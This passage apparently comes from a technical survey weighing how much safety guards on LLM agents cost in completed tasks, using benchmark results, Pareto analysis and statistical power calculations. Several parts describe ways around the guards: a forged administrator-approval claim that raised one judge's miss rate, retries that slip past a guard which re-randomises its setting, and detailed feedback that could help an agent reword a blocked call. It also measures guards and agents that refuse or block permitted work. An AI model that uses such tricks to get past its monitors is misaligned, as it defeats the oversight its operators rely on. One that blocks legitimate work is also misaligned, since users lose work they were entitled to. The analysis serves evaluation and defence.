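DreamGuard dominates TRACES, but no guard dominates any of the other four. DreamGuard flags about twice as many unsafe runs as AgentDoG-1.5, but DreamGuard, AgentDoG-1.5 and Llama-Guard-4 all have almost the same d′, so they may differ mainly in where their thresholds sit. However, d′ depends on the assumed shape of the curves, and a few extra false alarms would change it noticeably for the two guards that flag about 1% of safe runs. A direct test would set all three guards to flag the same share of safe runs, say 10%, and compare how many unsafe runs each catches.

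### Mixing two methods

A developer can always reach points between two methods by choosing one of them at random for each task. If method A handles a share p of the tasks and B handles the rest, the expected scores are

adherence = p·a₁ + (1 − p)·b₁

completion = p·a₂ + (1 − p)·b₂

As p goes from 0 to 1, this pair moves along the straight line from B to A. For example, using the bold agent for half the tasks and the cautious agent for the other half gives 74.5% adherence and 65% completion, which the moderate agent dominates.

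The line is a useful standard even if nobody would deploy the mixture, because a method below it does worse than choosing randomly between two existing options. PolicyGuard is only slightly above the line. Blocking a random 25% of runs outright and using DreamGuard on the rest would stop 32.5% of safe runs, the same as PolicyGuard, and 82.9% of unsafe runs. PolicyGuard stops 7.9 percentage points more of the unsafe runs than DreamGuard alone, but only 2.2 points more than this mixture.

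The guard has to choose between its strict and lenient settings once and keep that setting for the whole task. If it chooses again at each attempt, with equal probability, an agent that tries a forbidden payment up to four times will get it through 94% of the time. Mixing settings also treats identical tasks differently, which a finance department might find hard to explain to a supplier.

### Eight points from 100 cases

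Lin and colleagues also tested guards on a working agent, GPT-5.1 with simulated tools. Each guard checked every tool call before the call ran. One of the guards, DreamGuard, keeps a compact running summary of the agent's run and predicts how the next action would change it, then uses this prediction to estimate both the immediate danger and the risk building up over several steps. The test used 48 unsafe and 52 benign cases from ASSE-Security, and each guard had one setting.

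| Guard | Unsafe cases kept safe | Benign cases completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 (18.75%) | 49 (94.23%) |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 15 (31.25%) | 47 (90.38%) |
| SafePred | 20 (41.67%) | 35 (67.31%) |
| GuardAgent | 24 (50.00%) | 40 (76.92%) |
| PolicyGuard | 24 (50.00%) | 42 (80.77%) |
| TRACES | 27 (56.25%) | 47 (90.38%) |
| TS-Guard | 32 (66.67%) | 47 (90.38%) |
| DreamGuard | 35 (72.92%) | 47 (90.38%) |

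Only DreamGuard and the agent with no guard are undominated. DreamGuard ties with three other guards on benign cases and beats all of them on unsafe ones. The unguarded agent is undominated because it completed two more benign cases than DreamGuard.

These results come from 100 cases, and the order could change on new ones. DreamGuard's lead over TS-Guard is three cases, or 6.25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −12 to +25 points if the two results are treated as independent samples. Its lead over TRACES is also uncertain (−2 to +36), but its lead over the guards that kept half of the cases safe is clearer (+4 to +42). An unpaired comparison would need about 840 unsafe cases per guard to detect a true 6-point difference four times out of five.

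#### What paired outcomes would add

Both guards faced the same 48 unsafe cases, so a better analysis would count the cases where only one of them succeeded. The totals allow anything between these extremes:

| | Guards agree as often as possible | Guards disagree as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Only DreamGuard succeeds | 3 | 16 |
| Only TS-Guard succeeds | 0 | 13 |
| Approximate 95% interval for the lead | −1 to +13 points | −16 to +28 points |
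| Exact two-sided p-value | 0.25 | 0.71 |

The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if each disagreement were a fair coin toss. Pairing could narrow the interval greatly or widen it slightly, but three cases can't make the lead statistically significant on this test, because DreamGuard would have needed at least six wins and no losses.

Lin and colleagues report a significant paired difference (p < 0.05), but not how many cases favored each condition. They ran the experiment three times, so their test may have combined the runs. Repeating the same 48 cases shows how much a guard's score varies from run to run, but not how well the guard would do on other cases.

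### Hypervolume

Hypervolume reduces a frontier to one number. With two measures, it is the area of all the points that the frontier dominates, down to a chosen reference point. With rates written as fractions and a reference point of (0, 0), the area for the eight results above has two parts:

- DreamGuard covers a rectangle of 0.729 × 0.904 = 0.659.
- The unguarded agent adds a thin strip on top, 0.1875 × (0.942 − 0.904) = 0.007.

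The total hypervolume is 0.666. Without DreamGuard, TS-Guard would take its place on the frontier and the total would be 0.610. The whole gain of 0.056 comes from the same three cases, so hypervolume provides no new evidence that DreamGuard is better.

The choice of reference point can reverse a ranking. Measured from (0, 0), DreamGuard alone has a larger area (0.659) than TS-Guard and no guard taken as a pair (0.610). But a company that would reject anything below 90% completion might reasonably measure from (0, 0.9). DreamGuard's area then shrinks to 0.0028 and the pair's to 0.0098, which is more than three times as large, mostly because of the unguarded agent.

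Hypervolume also depends on the scale of each axis. Multiplying an axis by a constant changes every area by the same factor and doesn't affect the ranking, but switching to a logarithmic scale can change it. On a linear scale, cutting violations from 30% to 20% adds ten times as much area as cutting them from 2% to 1% at the same completion rate. On a logarithmic scale, the cut from 2% to 1% adds more. Evaluators who report hypervolume should therefore fix the reference point and scales before seeing the results, and publish the individual points as well.

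### What limits every threshold

Moving a threshold can't make a guard better at telling forbidden actions from permitted ones. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, turns this into an exact limit. (This is a different Ray from the author of the robot benchmark.) Imagine that a guard in the finance department scores 100 forbidden and 100 permitted actions as high, medium or low risk:

| Score | Forbidden actions | Permitted actions |
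|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 5 |
| Medium | 30 | 25 |
| Low | 10 | 70 |

Blocking only actions with high scores gives a 40% miss rate and a 5% false-block rate. Blocking those with medium scores as well lowers the miss rate to 10% but raises the false-block rate to 30%. If the department wants a miss rate of 25%, its best option is to block all the high-scoring actions and a random half of the medium-scoring ones, which gives a false-block rate of 17.5%. Any other rule based on the score alone would block more permitted actions for the same miss rate.

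The general result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem of statistics from 1933. Let φ(I) be the probability that a guard blocks an action given the information I. Its errors are

miss rate β = 1 − E[φ(I) | forbidden]

false-block rate α = E[φ(I) | permitted]

For any allowed miss rate, the rule with the lowest α blocks the actions whose information is most typical of forbidden actions relative to permitted ones, randomising at the boundary if necessary. Varying the allowed miss rate traces a curve that no threshold, wrapper or combination of guards can beat using the same information.

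More information can improve the curve, as when the finance guard reads the signature records and splits its medium group into signed and unsigned payments. But the guard must be able to use the information. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical actions in which only the source of the instruction changed, from the trusted user to untrusted tool output. A guard that saw only the action could not beat chance (50%) at scoring the unauthorised version higher. With the source shown, a 7-billion-parameter judge reached 96.7%, a 3-billion-parameter judge reached 56.1%, and a half-billion-parameter judge stayed at 50%.

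#### The same guard on two sets of actions

Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, illustrates that a guard's trade-off curve depends on the kind of violation. On 60 labelled tool calls, it missed 15% of violations and falsely blocked 9% of permitted actions. On items from AgentDojo, a benchmark about instructions that attackers plant in the data an agent reads, it missed 46% of violations and falsely blocked 10% of permitted items. Under the bell-curve assumption, lowering its AgentDojo miss rate to 15% would mean blocking about 36% of permitted items.

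The AgentDojo figure comes from 35 attacker goals, so the 95% interval for the miss rate is roughly 30% to 62%. Ray also gave the judges bare instructions rather than tool calls in context. A guard given the whole run might do better.

Very low miss rates can come with many false blocks. One judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed about 1% of the AgentDojo violations at one setting but blocked 78% of the permitted items. When Ray aimed for a miss rate of 5%, the calibration method made all 23 judges block everything, because it needs at least 19 examples of violations to support that target and each half of the data had only 17 or 18.

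An attacker can also move the curve. When Ray appended a short claim of administrator approval to the violations, Gemma-2-9B's miss rate at a fixed threshold rose from 23% to 80%. The miss rate rose by a statistically clear amount for 8 of the 11 judges tested.

#### When blocking changes what happens next

The Neyman–Pearson limit applies to one decision at a time, but in a real run the agent may respond to a block by giving up, finding a permitted route or trying something worse. Ray proves that a guard's error rates, even combined with recordings of unguarded runs, can't always determine how well the guard will perform in use. The proof compares two systems that behave identently until a guard blocks their first action. One then ends safely, while the other may propose a new violation. Preventing every violation requires more blocking in the second system, but the unguarded recordings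 can't distinguish the two.

A guard that remembers its earlier blocks can also do better than one that treats each action separately. In a small retry model, Ray calculates the fewest permitted proposals a guard can block on average while keeping the chance of a violation to 5%. The minimum is 0.55 per run for a guard with full memory and 1.14 for a fixed threshold. If the model of the agent's responses is known and finite, the best policy is a random choice, made once at the start of the run, between at most two fixed policies.

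Ray also ran a small agent on AgentDojo under attack, 949 times with each of two guards and 949 times without one:

| Guard | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

None of the three options (no guard, the 3-billion-parameter judge and the 7-billion-parameter judge) dominates another. The 7-billion judge completes 24.3% of tasks, slightly more than the 22.7% that a mix of the other two would complete at the same attack rate. But its apparent reduction in attacks could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and if it doesn't reduce them, the unguarded agent may dominate it.

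The two guards differ more clearly in paired results. In a rerun of 389 cases, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3-billion-parameter judge and 5 succeeded only with it (p = 0.0000024). For the 7-billion-parameter judge, the counts were 29 and 22, which is weak evidence of any benefit.

Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a guard as proof that blocking sends the agent down a different path. This is plausible, but some of these attacks may have succeeded by chance. Without any guard, the number of successful attacks on the same 389 cases fell from 45 in the first experiment to 38 in the rerun, so at least seven outcomes changed without any blocking. Running the unguarded agent several times would show how many attacks succeed in one run but not another by chance.

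### A risk budget as the threshold

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, measured a curve by varying one setting of a whole method. Their method, TAS, gives each run a risk budget that all its steps share:

1. The agent picks an action, and TAS samples 200 possible outputs from it.
2. TAS gives each output a risk cost and takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5%.
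3. If this average fits within the remaining budget, the action goes ahead and its cost comes out of the budget.
4. If it doesn't fit, TAS undoes the step and the agent tries another action. After a few failed tries, TAS ends the run with a safe standard reply.

Pan and colleagues tried budgets of 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 10,000 on four models while attackers added instructions directly to the user's request. They found that larger budgets let the agent complete more tasks but made it less safe, and they chose 20 as a practical compromise.

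A separate experiment, which removed the budget altogether, makes the benefit of going above 20 look small:

| Model | Successful attacks (budget of 20 → no budget) | Tasks completed when not attacked (budget of 20 → no budget) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 43.50% → 87.75% | 58.25% → 54.00% |
| Qwen2-72B | 48.35% → 99.75% | 22.00% → 23.00% |
| GPT-4o | 40.35% → 73.25% | 79.50% → 80.00% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.40% → 81.25% | 94.75% → 94.50% |

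For Llama3-70B and GPT-5.2, a budget of 20 dominates no budget. For the other two models, removing the budget raises completion by a point or less and attack success by 33 to 51 points. These results are hard to reconcile with completion continuing to rise up to a budget of 10,000, which should behave almost like no budget. If there is a real trade-off, it is probably at budgets below 20, where TAS rejects more harmless steps.

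The choice of budget also gives TAS an advantage over the other defences. Pan and colleagues set it to 20 after seeing results for the same models and type of attack that they used in the main comparison, where the other defences appear at one setting each. It would be fairer to choose each method's setting on one set of tasks and compare the methods on another.

### Adding a third axis

A method that dominates on safety and completion may cost more to run. Averaged over the four models, TAS dominates every other defence in the direct-attack test until computation counts as well:

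| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not attacked | Computation (no defence = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instruction | 76.84% | 61.38% | 0.98 |
| None | 76.89% | 61.81% | 1.00 |
| Paraphrasing | 63.91% | 62.00% | 1.10 |
| Rewriting | 65.04% | 59.75% | 1.12 |
| Delimiters | 74.99% | 60.69% | 1.14 |
| TAS | 45.15% | 63.63% | 2.34 |

When computation is included as the third axis, paraphrasing, the extra instruction and using no defence join TAS on the frontier. Rewriting and delimiters do not, because paraphrasing is safer, completes more tasks and uses less computation than either. TAS is still the best choice for someone who can double the computation.

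Averaging over models also hides the fact that TAS dominates every alternative only for GPT-5.2. Each of the other three models completes slightly more tasks with at least one alternative than with TAS, but more attacks succeed.

Adding a third axis doesn't put a method on the Pareto frontier if the method that beats it on the first two axes also beats it on the third. On ASSE-Security, DreamGuard took 16 milliseconds per call, less than any of the six other guards whose speed Lin and colleagues report. Counting delay therefore wouldn't put any of those six on the frontier, though the unguarded agent would stay on it. Lin and colleagues don't report a time for TS-Guard, which could still be on the frontier if it is fast enough.

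Apart from ties, adding an axis can only enlarge the frontier, and with enough axes nearly every method is undominated. Chance differences on an unimportant measure can also determine which methods are on the frontier. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) measured 48 combinations of safety prompts and filters on a chat model. With no safety prompt, one filter setting beat having no filter on both kinds of attack, on harmless prompts and on average response time. The filter itself added about a tenth of a second, but the model happened to generate its answers slightly faster in those runs. If those runs had been slightly slower, the unfiltered model would have stayed on the frontier.

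Counting interruptions can also change which methods are dominated. Suppose one guard in the finance department blocks doubtful payments without asking anyone, for 90% adherence and 80% completion. Another asks an employee about them, for 95% adherence and 88% completion, but asks 40 questions per 100 legitimate tasks. The second guard dominates on adherence and completion, but neither guard dominates once questions are counted too. If each question takes three minutes to answer, employees spend two hours per 100 legitimate tasks to get eight more completed, or 15 minutes for each additional task.

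## Measured costs of guards that check or block actions

A guard's false flags can make an agent fail permitted tasks. The number of failures depends on how often the guard raises false flags and on what the agent can still do afterwards. Suppose a guard checks 20 tool calls in a legitimate task and wrongly flags 2% of permitted calls. If its errors are independent, about 33% of such tasks will get at least one false flag. If a flag ends the run, the agent fails all of those flagged tasks. If it can still finish four in five of them, false flags make it fail only about 7% of all tasks.

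### Four responses to a flag

Suppose the finance agent has ten payments to make. The sixth is a returned payment, and the procedure allows the agent to re-send it with the override, but the guard flags the call by mistake.

| Response | Effect on the ten payments |
|---|---|
| End the run | The sixth payment and the four after it stay unsent |
| Block the action | The sixth stays unsent unless the agent finds another permitted way to send it, but the agent can go on to the seventh |
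| Return feedback | The agent learns what triggered the flag, checks the procedure and can propose a call that the guard accepts |
| Switch to a recovery policy | Another program takes over, perhaps saving the sixth payment as a draft for an employee, before the agent resumes |

The response also matters when the flag is correct. If the sixth payment really lacked a signature, ending the run would still leave four permitted payments unsent.

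Many guards combine these responses, and they differ in how much feedback they give the agent. Detailed feedback helps an honest agent correct a mistake, but it could also help an agent under pressure reword a forbidden call to get it past the guard.

### Ending the run or returning feedback

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these responses using the same guard model, TS-Guard, which came second to DreamGuard in the test by Lin and colleagues. In one version, a flag ends the run. In the other, the agent receives the guard's full output before the call executes and can change its plan. The output includes a short analysis, a safety rating, and a judgment of whether the call is linked to an attack.

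The tests came from AgentDojo and ASB, a similar attack benchmark. ASB's direct attacks put the malicious instruction in the user's request, and its indirect attacks put it in the data the agent reads. Each cell below gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of legitimate tasks completed.

| Agent and test | No guard | Flag ends the run | Flag returns feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
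| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 56.2% / 26.9% | 1.0% / 20.8% | 1.2% / 42.8% |
| GPT-4o, ASB direct | 82.3% / 12.5% | 5.5% / 2.8% | 6.8% / 18.9% |
| GPT-4o, ASB indirect | 80.0% / 48.0% | 5.5% / 46.6% | 6.2% / 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 17.6% / 42.6% | 1.1% / 36.5% | 1.8% / 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB direct | 95.3% / 18.8% | 5.8% / 4.0% | 7.3% / 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB indirect | 86.5% / 52.3% | 6.5% / 50.0% | 7.0% / 58.1% |

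Ending the run lowered completion in all six rows. Compared with ending the run, feedback let through slightly more attacks, at most 1.5 percentage points, but raised completion by 2 to 26 points. Most people would probably accept the extra attacks for the higher completion.

Unlike the other version, the one that ends the run is built on an existing system, LlamaFirewall, which adds a separate filter for incoming text. That filter may account for some of the drop in task completion.

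These completion rates were also measured under attack, so they don't show how much either version reduces completion on ordinary work. An unguarded agent that follows a planted instruction often fails its real task, and feedback can return the agent to that task. Feedback can't improve completion this way when there is no attack. Ending the run should also reduce completion less on ordinary work, because only false flags would end a legitimate task.

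False flags could still be common. TS-Guard's published accuracy and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of safe calls in recorded AgentDojo steps. At that rate, an agent making four safe calls per task would get at least one false flag in about a quarter of its tasks. But the recordings include attacks, so the rate may be lower on tasks without them.

#### What makes feedback useful

Feedback helps only if the guard is usually right. Mou and colleagues gave GPT-4o feedback from another guard, ShieldAgent, which wrongly flagged about 54% of safe calls by the same calculation. The agent then completed 24.9% of the AgentDojo tasks, slightly fewer than with no guard.

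The content of the feedback also affects task completion and attack success. On ASB's indirect attacks, Qwen2.5-14B completed 58.1% of the tasks when it received TS-Guard's full output, and 7.0% of the attacks succeeded. When it received only the safety rating, it completed 52.5% of the tasks and 26.0% of the attacks succeeded. An agent told only that a call is "unsafe" may not detect that the instruction behind it came from an attacker, so it may try to follow the instruction in another way.

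### Letting a recovery policy take over

Blocking an action is not always safe, because a moving car that receives no steering command can still hit something. The guard in *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore has its own policy for getting out of danger.

Their main test uses a simulated car that moves at constant speed past two obstacles. A language model reads a description of the scene and chooses to steer left, right or straight. Let ℓ(s) be the distance from the car to the nearest obstacle or road edge in state s, with negative values meaning a crash. The safety value of a situation z is

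V(z) = max over π of [min over t of ℓ(sₜ)]

where π is a way of steering and t is time. The inner part is the closest the car comes to an obstacle, and the outer part chooses the steering that keeps that distance as large as possible. If V is negative, no steering can prevent a crash. The guard, called ReGuard, learns to estimate this value for each proposed action. If the estimate is positive, the agent's action goes ahead, and otherwise ReGuard steers.

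When ReGuard steered at every step, the car reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and crashed or left the road in 18.8%. GPT-4o, with no training for the task, reached the goal in 31.7%. Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to guard three smaller language models, and it achieved higher success rates than a guard that could only stop. The stop-only guard had the lowest failure rate only because it could end the simulation just before a crash. It did not raise the success rate above that of the unguarded models.

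#### Flagging early enough

A recovery policy works only if the guard acts while recovery is still possible. Pandya and colleagues combined the stop-only guard's detector with a recovery policy that reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered throughout, but the combination barely improved success over the unguarded models. The detector had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often flagged the danger when it was too late to turn.

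ReGuard looks further ahead but overestimates how well its own recovery policy works. It wrongly blocked only about 1% of the actions after which the best possible steering could still have avoided a crash. However, it allowed 44% of the actions after which its own recovery policy would fail.

#### Advising a driver

The clearest before-and-after figures come from a different test, in which the guard gives spoken-style advice to a simulated human driver:

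| Driver | Reached the goal (without → with guard) | Crashed or left the road (without → with guard) | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9% → 64.2% | 54.7% → 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Listens only to urgent advice | 26.4% → 41.6% | 67.8% → 57.1% | 72.4% |

The guard raised the ordinary driver's completion by 19.3 points and, if avoiding a crash counts as adherence, raised its adherence from 45.3% to 74.6%. But about 10% of the guarded runs neither reached the goal nor failed, compared with 0.4% without the guard, so some prevented crashes became unfinished trips.

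The guard received the correct steering action in this test, so the figures mainly measure how well it persuaded the driver. The driver was also a fairly weak model, and the guard intervened in most steps. A better driver would have less to gain from the guard and might lose more from unnecessary interventions.

ReGuard's training rewarded it for reaching the goal as well as for avoiding danger, so it is partly a second agent doing the same task. That may be practical for a narrow job with a realistic simulator, but it would be harder in the finance department, where the recovery policy would need to handle each kind of payment. In the only office-like test, keeping a shopping cart under $50, ReGuard succeeded on seven of eight starting carts, the same number as GPT-4o without a guard.

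### Predicting what an action will do

Some guards, like DreamGuard, predict the consequences of each action. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested whether the predictions help, in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026). They compared three versions of each agent:

1. The agent works without predictions.
2. In the advisory version, the agent can ask for a prediction and then decide what to do with it.
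3. In the binding version, the guard obtains a prediction for each action it checks. If it blocks the action, the agent receives feedback and proposes another, which the guard checks again.

In the main comparison, the same model was both agent and predictor. The table shows results on HarnessAudit, a set of digital office tasks. Each cell gives the adherence score, then the completion score. Both scores run from 0 to 100 and allow partial credit, so neither is the percentage of runs that passed.

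| Model | No prediction | Advisory | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 / 83.63 | 73.40 / 84.42 | 85.10 / 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 / 88.07 | 70.12 / 88.21 | 72.20 / 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 / 85.69 | 62.54 / 84.22 | 74.50 / 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 / 89.81 | 75.12 / 83.31 | 78.29 / 85.15 |

The binding version raised adherence for all four models, but its effect on completion varied. GPT-5.6-Terra gained 5.78 points of adherence and lost 4.66 of completion, or about 0.8 points of completion lost for each point of adherence gained. The ratio was about the same for GLM-5.3-Flash and about 0.15 for Qwen3.5-27B. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored higher on both measures with the binding version than with no predictions, although its completion gain of 0.09 points is too small to mean much.

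The advisory version lowered adherence for two models. For GPT-5.6-Terra, it also reduced completion more than the binding version did and resulted in lower adherence. Leaving the decision to the agent therefore doesn't always preserve more completion.

The gains did not carry over to IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. The binding version raised the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety for only one of the four models, Gemini-3.7-Flash (from 20.4% to 33.0%), and lowered it for the other three. Overall task success fell by 3.5 to 4.5 points for three models and did not change for the fourth.

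Some of these differences may be noise. In the advisory version on IS-Bench, GPT-5.6-Terra never used the prediction tool, yet its confirmed safe completion was 5.5 points lower than when the tool wasn't available. Either results vary that much between runs, or just offering the tool changes the agent's behaviour. In both cases, a change of a few points on IS-Bench isn't good evidence about the effect of the predictions.

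#### Wrong predictions can raise adherence

Zhao and colleagues also tampered with the predictions in the binding version, using Qwen3.5-27B on HarnessAudit:

| Prediction given to the guard and agent | Adherence | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a separate copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |

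Inverting the guard's predictions produced the highest adherence score, but the agent completed almost no tasks, presumably because the guard blocked harmless actions and left the agent few chances to break a rule.

Trying an action in a copy of the environment (the last row) improved neither score, even though it shows the action's immediate effect more reliably than a prediction does. Knowing the effect of one action doesn't prevent a violation several steps later. Agents may also misuse accurate information. In some transcripts, they treated a low-risk prediction as permission to go ahead without further checks.

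This kind of tampering would be a useful control for any guard. If blocking the same share of actions at random raises adherence just as much, the guard isn't improving adherence by recognising violations.

Binding predictions also raised average token use per task on HarnessAudit from about 135,000 to 850,000, or 6.3 times as much. On IS-Bench, they roughly tripled it.

### Training a guard to block less

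Training can also reduce the number of false blocks a guard makes. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard on pairs of runs that are identical up to a certain step, where one takes a safe action and the other an unsafe one. They added harmless tasks that use the same tools so that the guard would not learn to treat a tool's name as a sign of danger.

After the first stage of training, the guard correctly judged 91.1% of unsafe actions but only 69.3% of safe ones. In the second stage, training gives more weight to whichever group the guard currently judges less accurately. Leaving out some adjustments, if g is accuracy on safe actions minus accuracy on unsafe ones, the weights are

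safe actions: 1 + λ · max(−g, 0)

unsafe actions: 1 + λ · max(g, 0)

with λ set to 2. If accuracy is 75% on safe actions and 88% on unsafe ones, g is −0.13, so safe actions get a weight of 1.26 and unsafe ones a weight of 1.

The balanced guard correctly judged 78.4% of safe actions and 86.4% of unsafe ones, compared with 75.3% and 88.3% after ordinary second-stage training. Under the bell-curve assumption, d′ is about 1.88 with balancing and 1.87 without it. Balancing therefore seems to have traded some accuracy on unsafe actions for more accuracy on safe ones, without making the guard much better at telling them apart.

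The new position was still useful. Zheng and colleagues tested the guard on a working agent. They blocked flagged calls and sent the agent a message asking it to reconsider, without revealing the guard's reasons. AgentDyn is an attack benchmark with longer and less predictable tasks than AgentDojo, and AgentHarm contains both openly harmful and harmless tasks. Each cell gives attack success, or a score for malicious actions in the case of AgentHarm, followed by completion of legitimate tasks.

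| Test | No guard | Guard without balancing | Balanced guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% / 89.7% | 0.9% / 85.3% | 1.2% / 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% / 73.3% | 9.0% / 60.0% | 9.3% / 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 / 70.9% | Not reported | 3.4 / 52.8% |

Balancing recovered 5.4 points of completion on AgentDojo and 6.7 on AgentDyn, while attack success rose by only 0.3 points on each.

In the headline result, the guard cut attack success by 77.3% and lowered task completion by 2.8 points. The 2.8 points is the average of a 1-point gain on AgentDojo and a 6.6-point loss on AgentDyn. It leaves out AgentHarm, where the guard lowered completion by 18.1 points. The AgentDyn loss is also uncertain, because the published rates fit a set of 60 legitimate tasks, and in a set that size the loss would be about four tasks.

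AgentHarm also shows a steep trade-off across guards. With ShieldAgent, the agent had a lower malicious score than with TS-Guard (1.3 versus 5.4), but it also completed fewer legitimate tasks (18.7% versus 58.4%).

The guard's errors help explain the losses. Of 307 false alarms in tests on recorded runs, 134 (44%) were harmless uses of sensitive tools, even though the training data included examples of such use. In another 79 (26%), the agent had met something suspicious and handled it safely. In the finance department, such a guard might flag a permitted use of the override, or the agent's report that it had correctly declined to send an unsigned payment.

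StepGuard added much less overhead than the predictive guards. Each check took about 0.6 seconds, and together they made up 7% of the time spent on an AgentDojo task.

### Guards compared with added instructions

An instruction adds less overhead than a guard because it doesn't require a check on each call. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using six models on 580 scenarios, such as handling customer orders and managing calendars. About a third of the scenarios contain complications such as tool errors, missing data or planted instructions.

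The three guards check whether a call has valid arguments, whether the agent has skipped a required tool, and whether a call is unnecessary. If a guard finds a problem, the agent gets feedback and up to two retries. If the problem remains, the system blocks the call and alerts a person.

Adding safety instructions changed the overall score by between −0.3 and +0.4 points for GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and raised it by 5.5 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. The guards did better than the instructions for every model, with gains from 2.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro to 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

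Naik and colleagues also report what happened to individual scenarios when they added the guards to Claude Opus 4.5:

| Result without guards | Scenarios | Passed with guards | Failed with guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 151 | 30 | 121 |
| Passed | 429 | 427 | 2 |

In these paired results, the guards fixed 30 scenarios and may have spoiled 2, a split that is very unlikely to be chance. The two losses are 0.5% of the scenarios that had passed, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 1.7%.

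But the scores measure whether the agent used the right tools and gave a correct answer, not whether it kept rules under pressure. One of the guards also points out a skipped step, which leads the agent to do more work. It is therefore not surprising that these guards reduced completion only slightly, and the result doesn't show that a guard against forbidden actions would have an equally small effect.

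The evaluation also relies heavily on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which helped create the scenarios, powered the guards and judged the results. The guards may therefore have steered agents towards answers that the same model would rate as correct. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells a platform for building agents.

### Testing claims of zero cost

A small test can miss a real cost. The ReDiR paper, which presents a method for making agents safer, reports no false refusals in 50 benign tasks. If the true rate were 6%, a test of 50 independent tasks would still find none about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045), so the result is compatible with a true rate near 6%. At that rate, an agent given 200 legitimate tasks a day in a finance department would wrongly refuse about 12 of them.

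If a test finds no false refusals in n independent tasks, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 tasks with no false refusals, or more if many of the tasks are variations on the same few situations.

A guard's effect on task completion can also be hard to detect if the agent fails most tasks anyway, because blocking a task the agent would have failed doesn't change the completion rate. RAIL Guard's developers claim that their guard doesn't measurably reduce completion, but completion rates in their test were only 34% to 38%.

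Suppose a guard spoils 10% of tasks, chosen at random. The size of the visible loss depends on how many tasks the agent completes without it:

| Completion without the guard | Completion with the guard | Visible loss | Tasks needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 9 points | About 240 |
| 36% | 32.4% | 3.6 points | About 2,700 |

The last column is the number of tasks needed to detect the loss four times out of five if the two conditions are compared as independent samples. With a few hundred tasks, an evaluator would probably miss the loss at 36% completion. The loss is even harder to detect if the agent succeeds mainly on easy tasks that give the guard little to flag. The same guard could then cause a stronger agent to fail many more tasks.

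A better test starts with legitimate tasks that the agent can usually complete and counts how many it fails with the guard, as in the second row of the Guardian Agent Bench results. The evaluator should also rerun those tasks without the guard, because the agent will have completed some by luck the first time.

The evaluator also has to count every lost task, not just refusals. In tests by Chen and colleagues, one harness more than halved completion of feasible tasks without causing any false stops. A guard could similarly reduce completion without causing refusals if its feedback distracts the agent or its retries use up the step limit.

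A claim of "no significant difference" doesn't establish that a guard doesn't reduce performance either. Before running the test, the evaluator can set the largest acceptable loss, say 2 percentage points, and then check whether the confidence interval rules out anything larger. With that limit, the 50 tasks in the ReDiR test are too few, because even a perfect result can't rule out a loss of 6 percentage points.

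## Measured costs of changing the agent's own decisions

Developers can also make an agent more careful by changing how it decides, through its instructions, the conversation before a task, its training, or a step that revises its reasoning. These methods leave no log of blocked actions. If the finance agent declines a permitted payment, an evaluator can't look up which check stopped it and has to run the same legitimate tasks with and without the change.

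### Telling the agent when to quit

Bonagiri and colleagues tested an option to quit on the 144 tasks of ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates the tools. The requests are well meant but leave out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to send an entire Bitcoin balance to the wallet address saved in a note, and the note turns out to contain two addresses. Twelve models attempted the tasks with three prompts:

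- The baseline prompt doesn't mention quitting.
- The simple prompt adds that the agent may quit at any time.
- The specified prompt says that the agent must quit if it can't rule out harm from any available action, or if it lacks the information or knowledge to act safely. It also tells the agent not to quit while it has a safe action left or can safely find out more.

A judge model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The simple prompt raised average safety by 0.17, and the specified prompt raised it by 0.40. Average helpfulness fell by less than 0.01 with the simple prompt and by 0.03 with the specified one. Quitting has the same effect as giving a final answer, which agents could already do under the baseline prompt, so the larger gain probably comes from being told when to stop. Five of the models show how much the results varied:

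| Model | Safety (baseline → specified) | Helpfulness (baseline → specified) | Runs in which the agent quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
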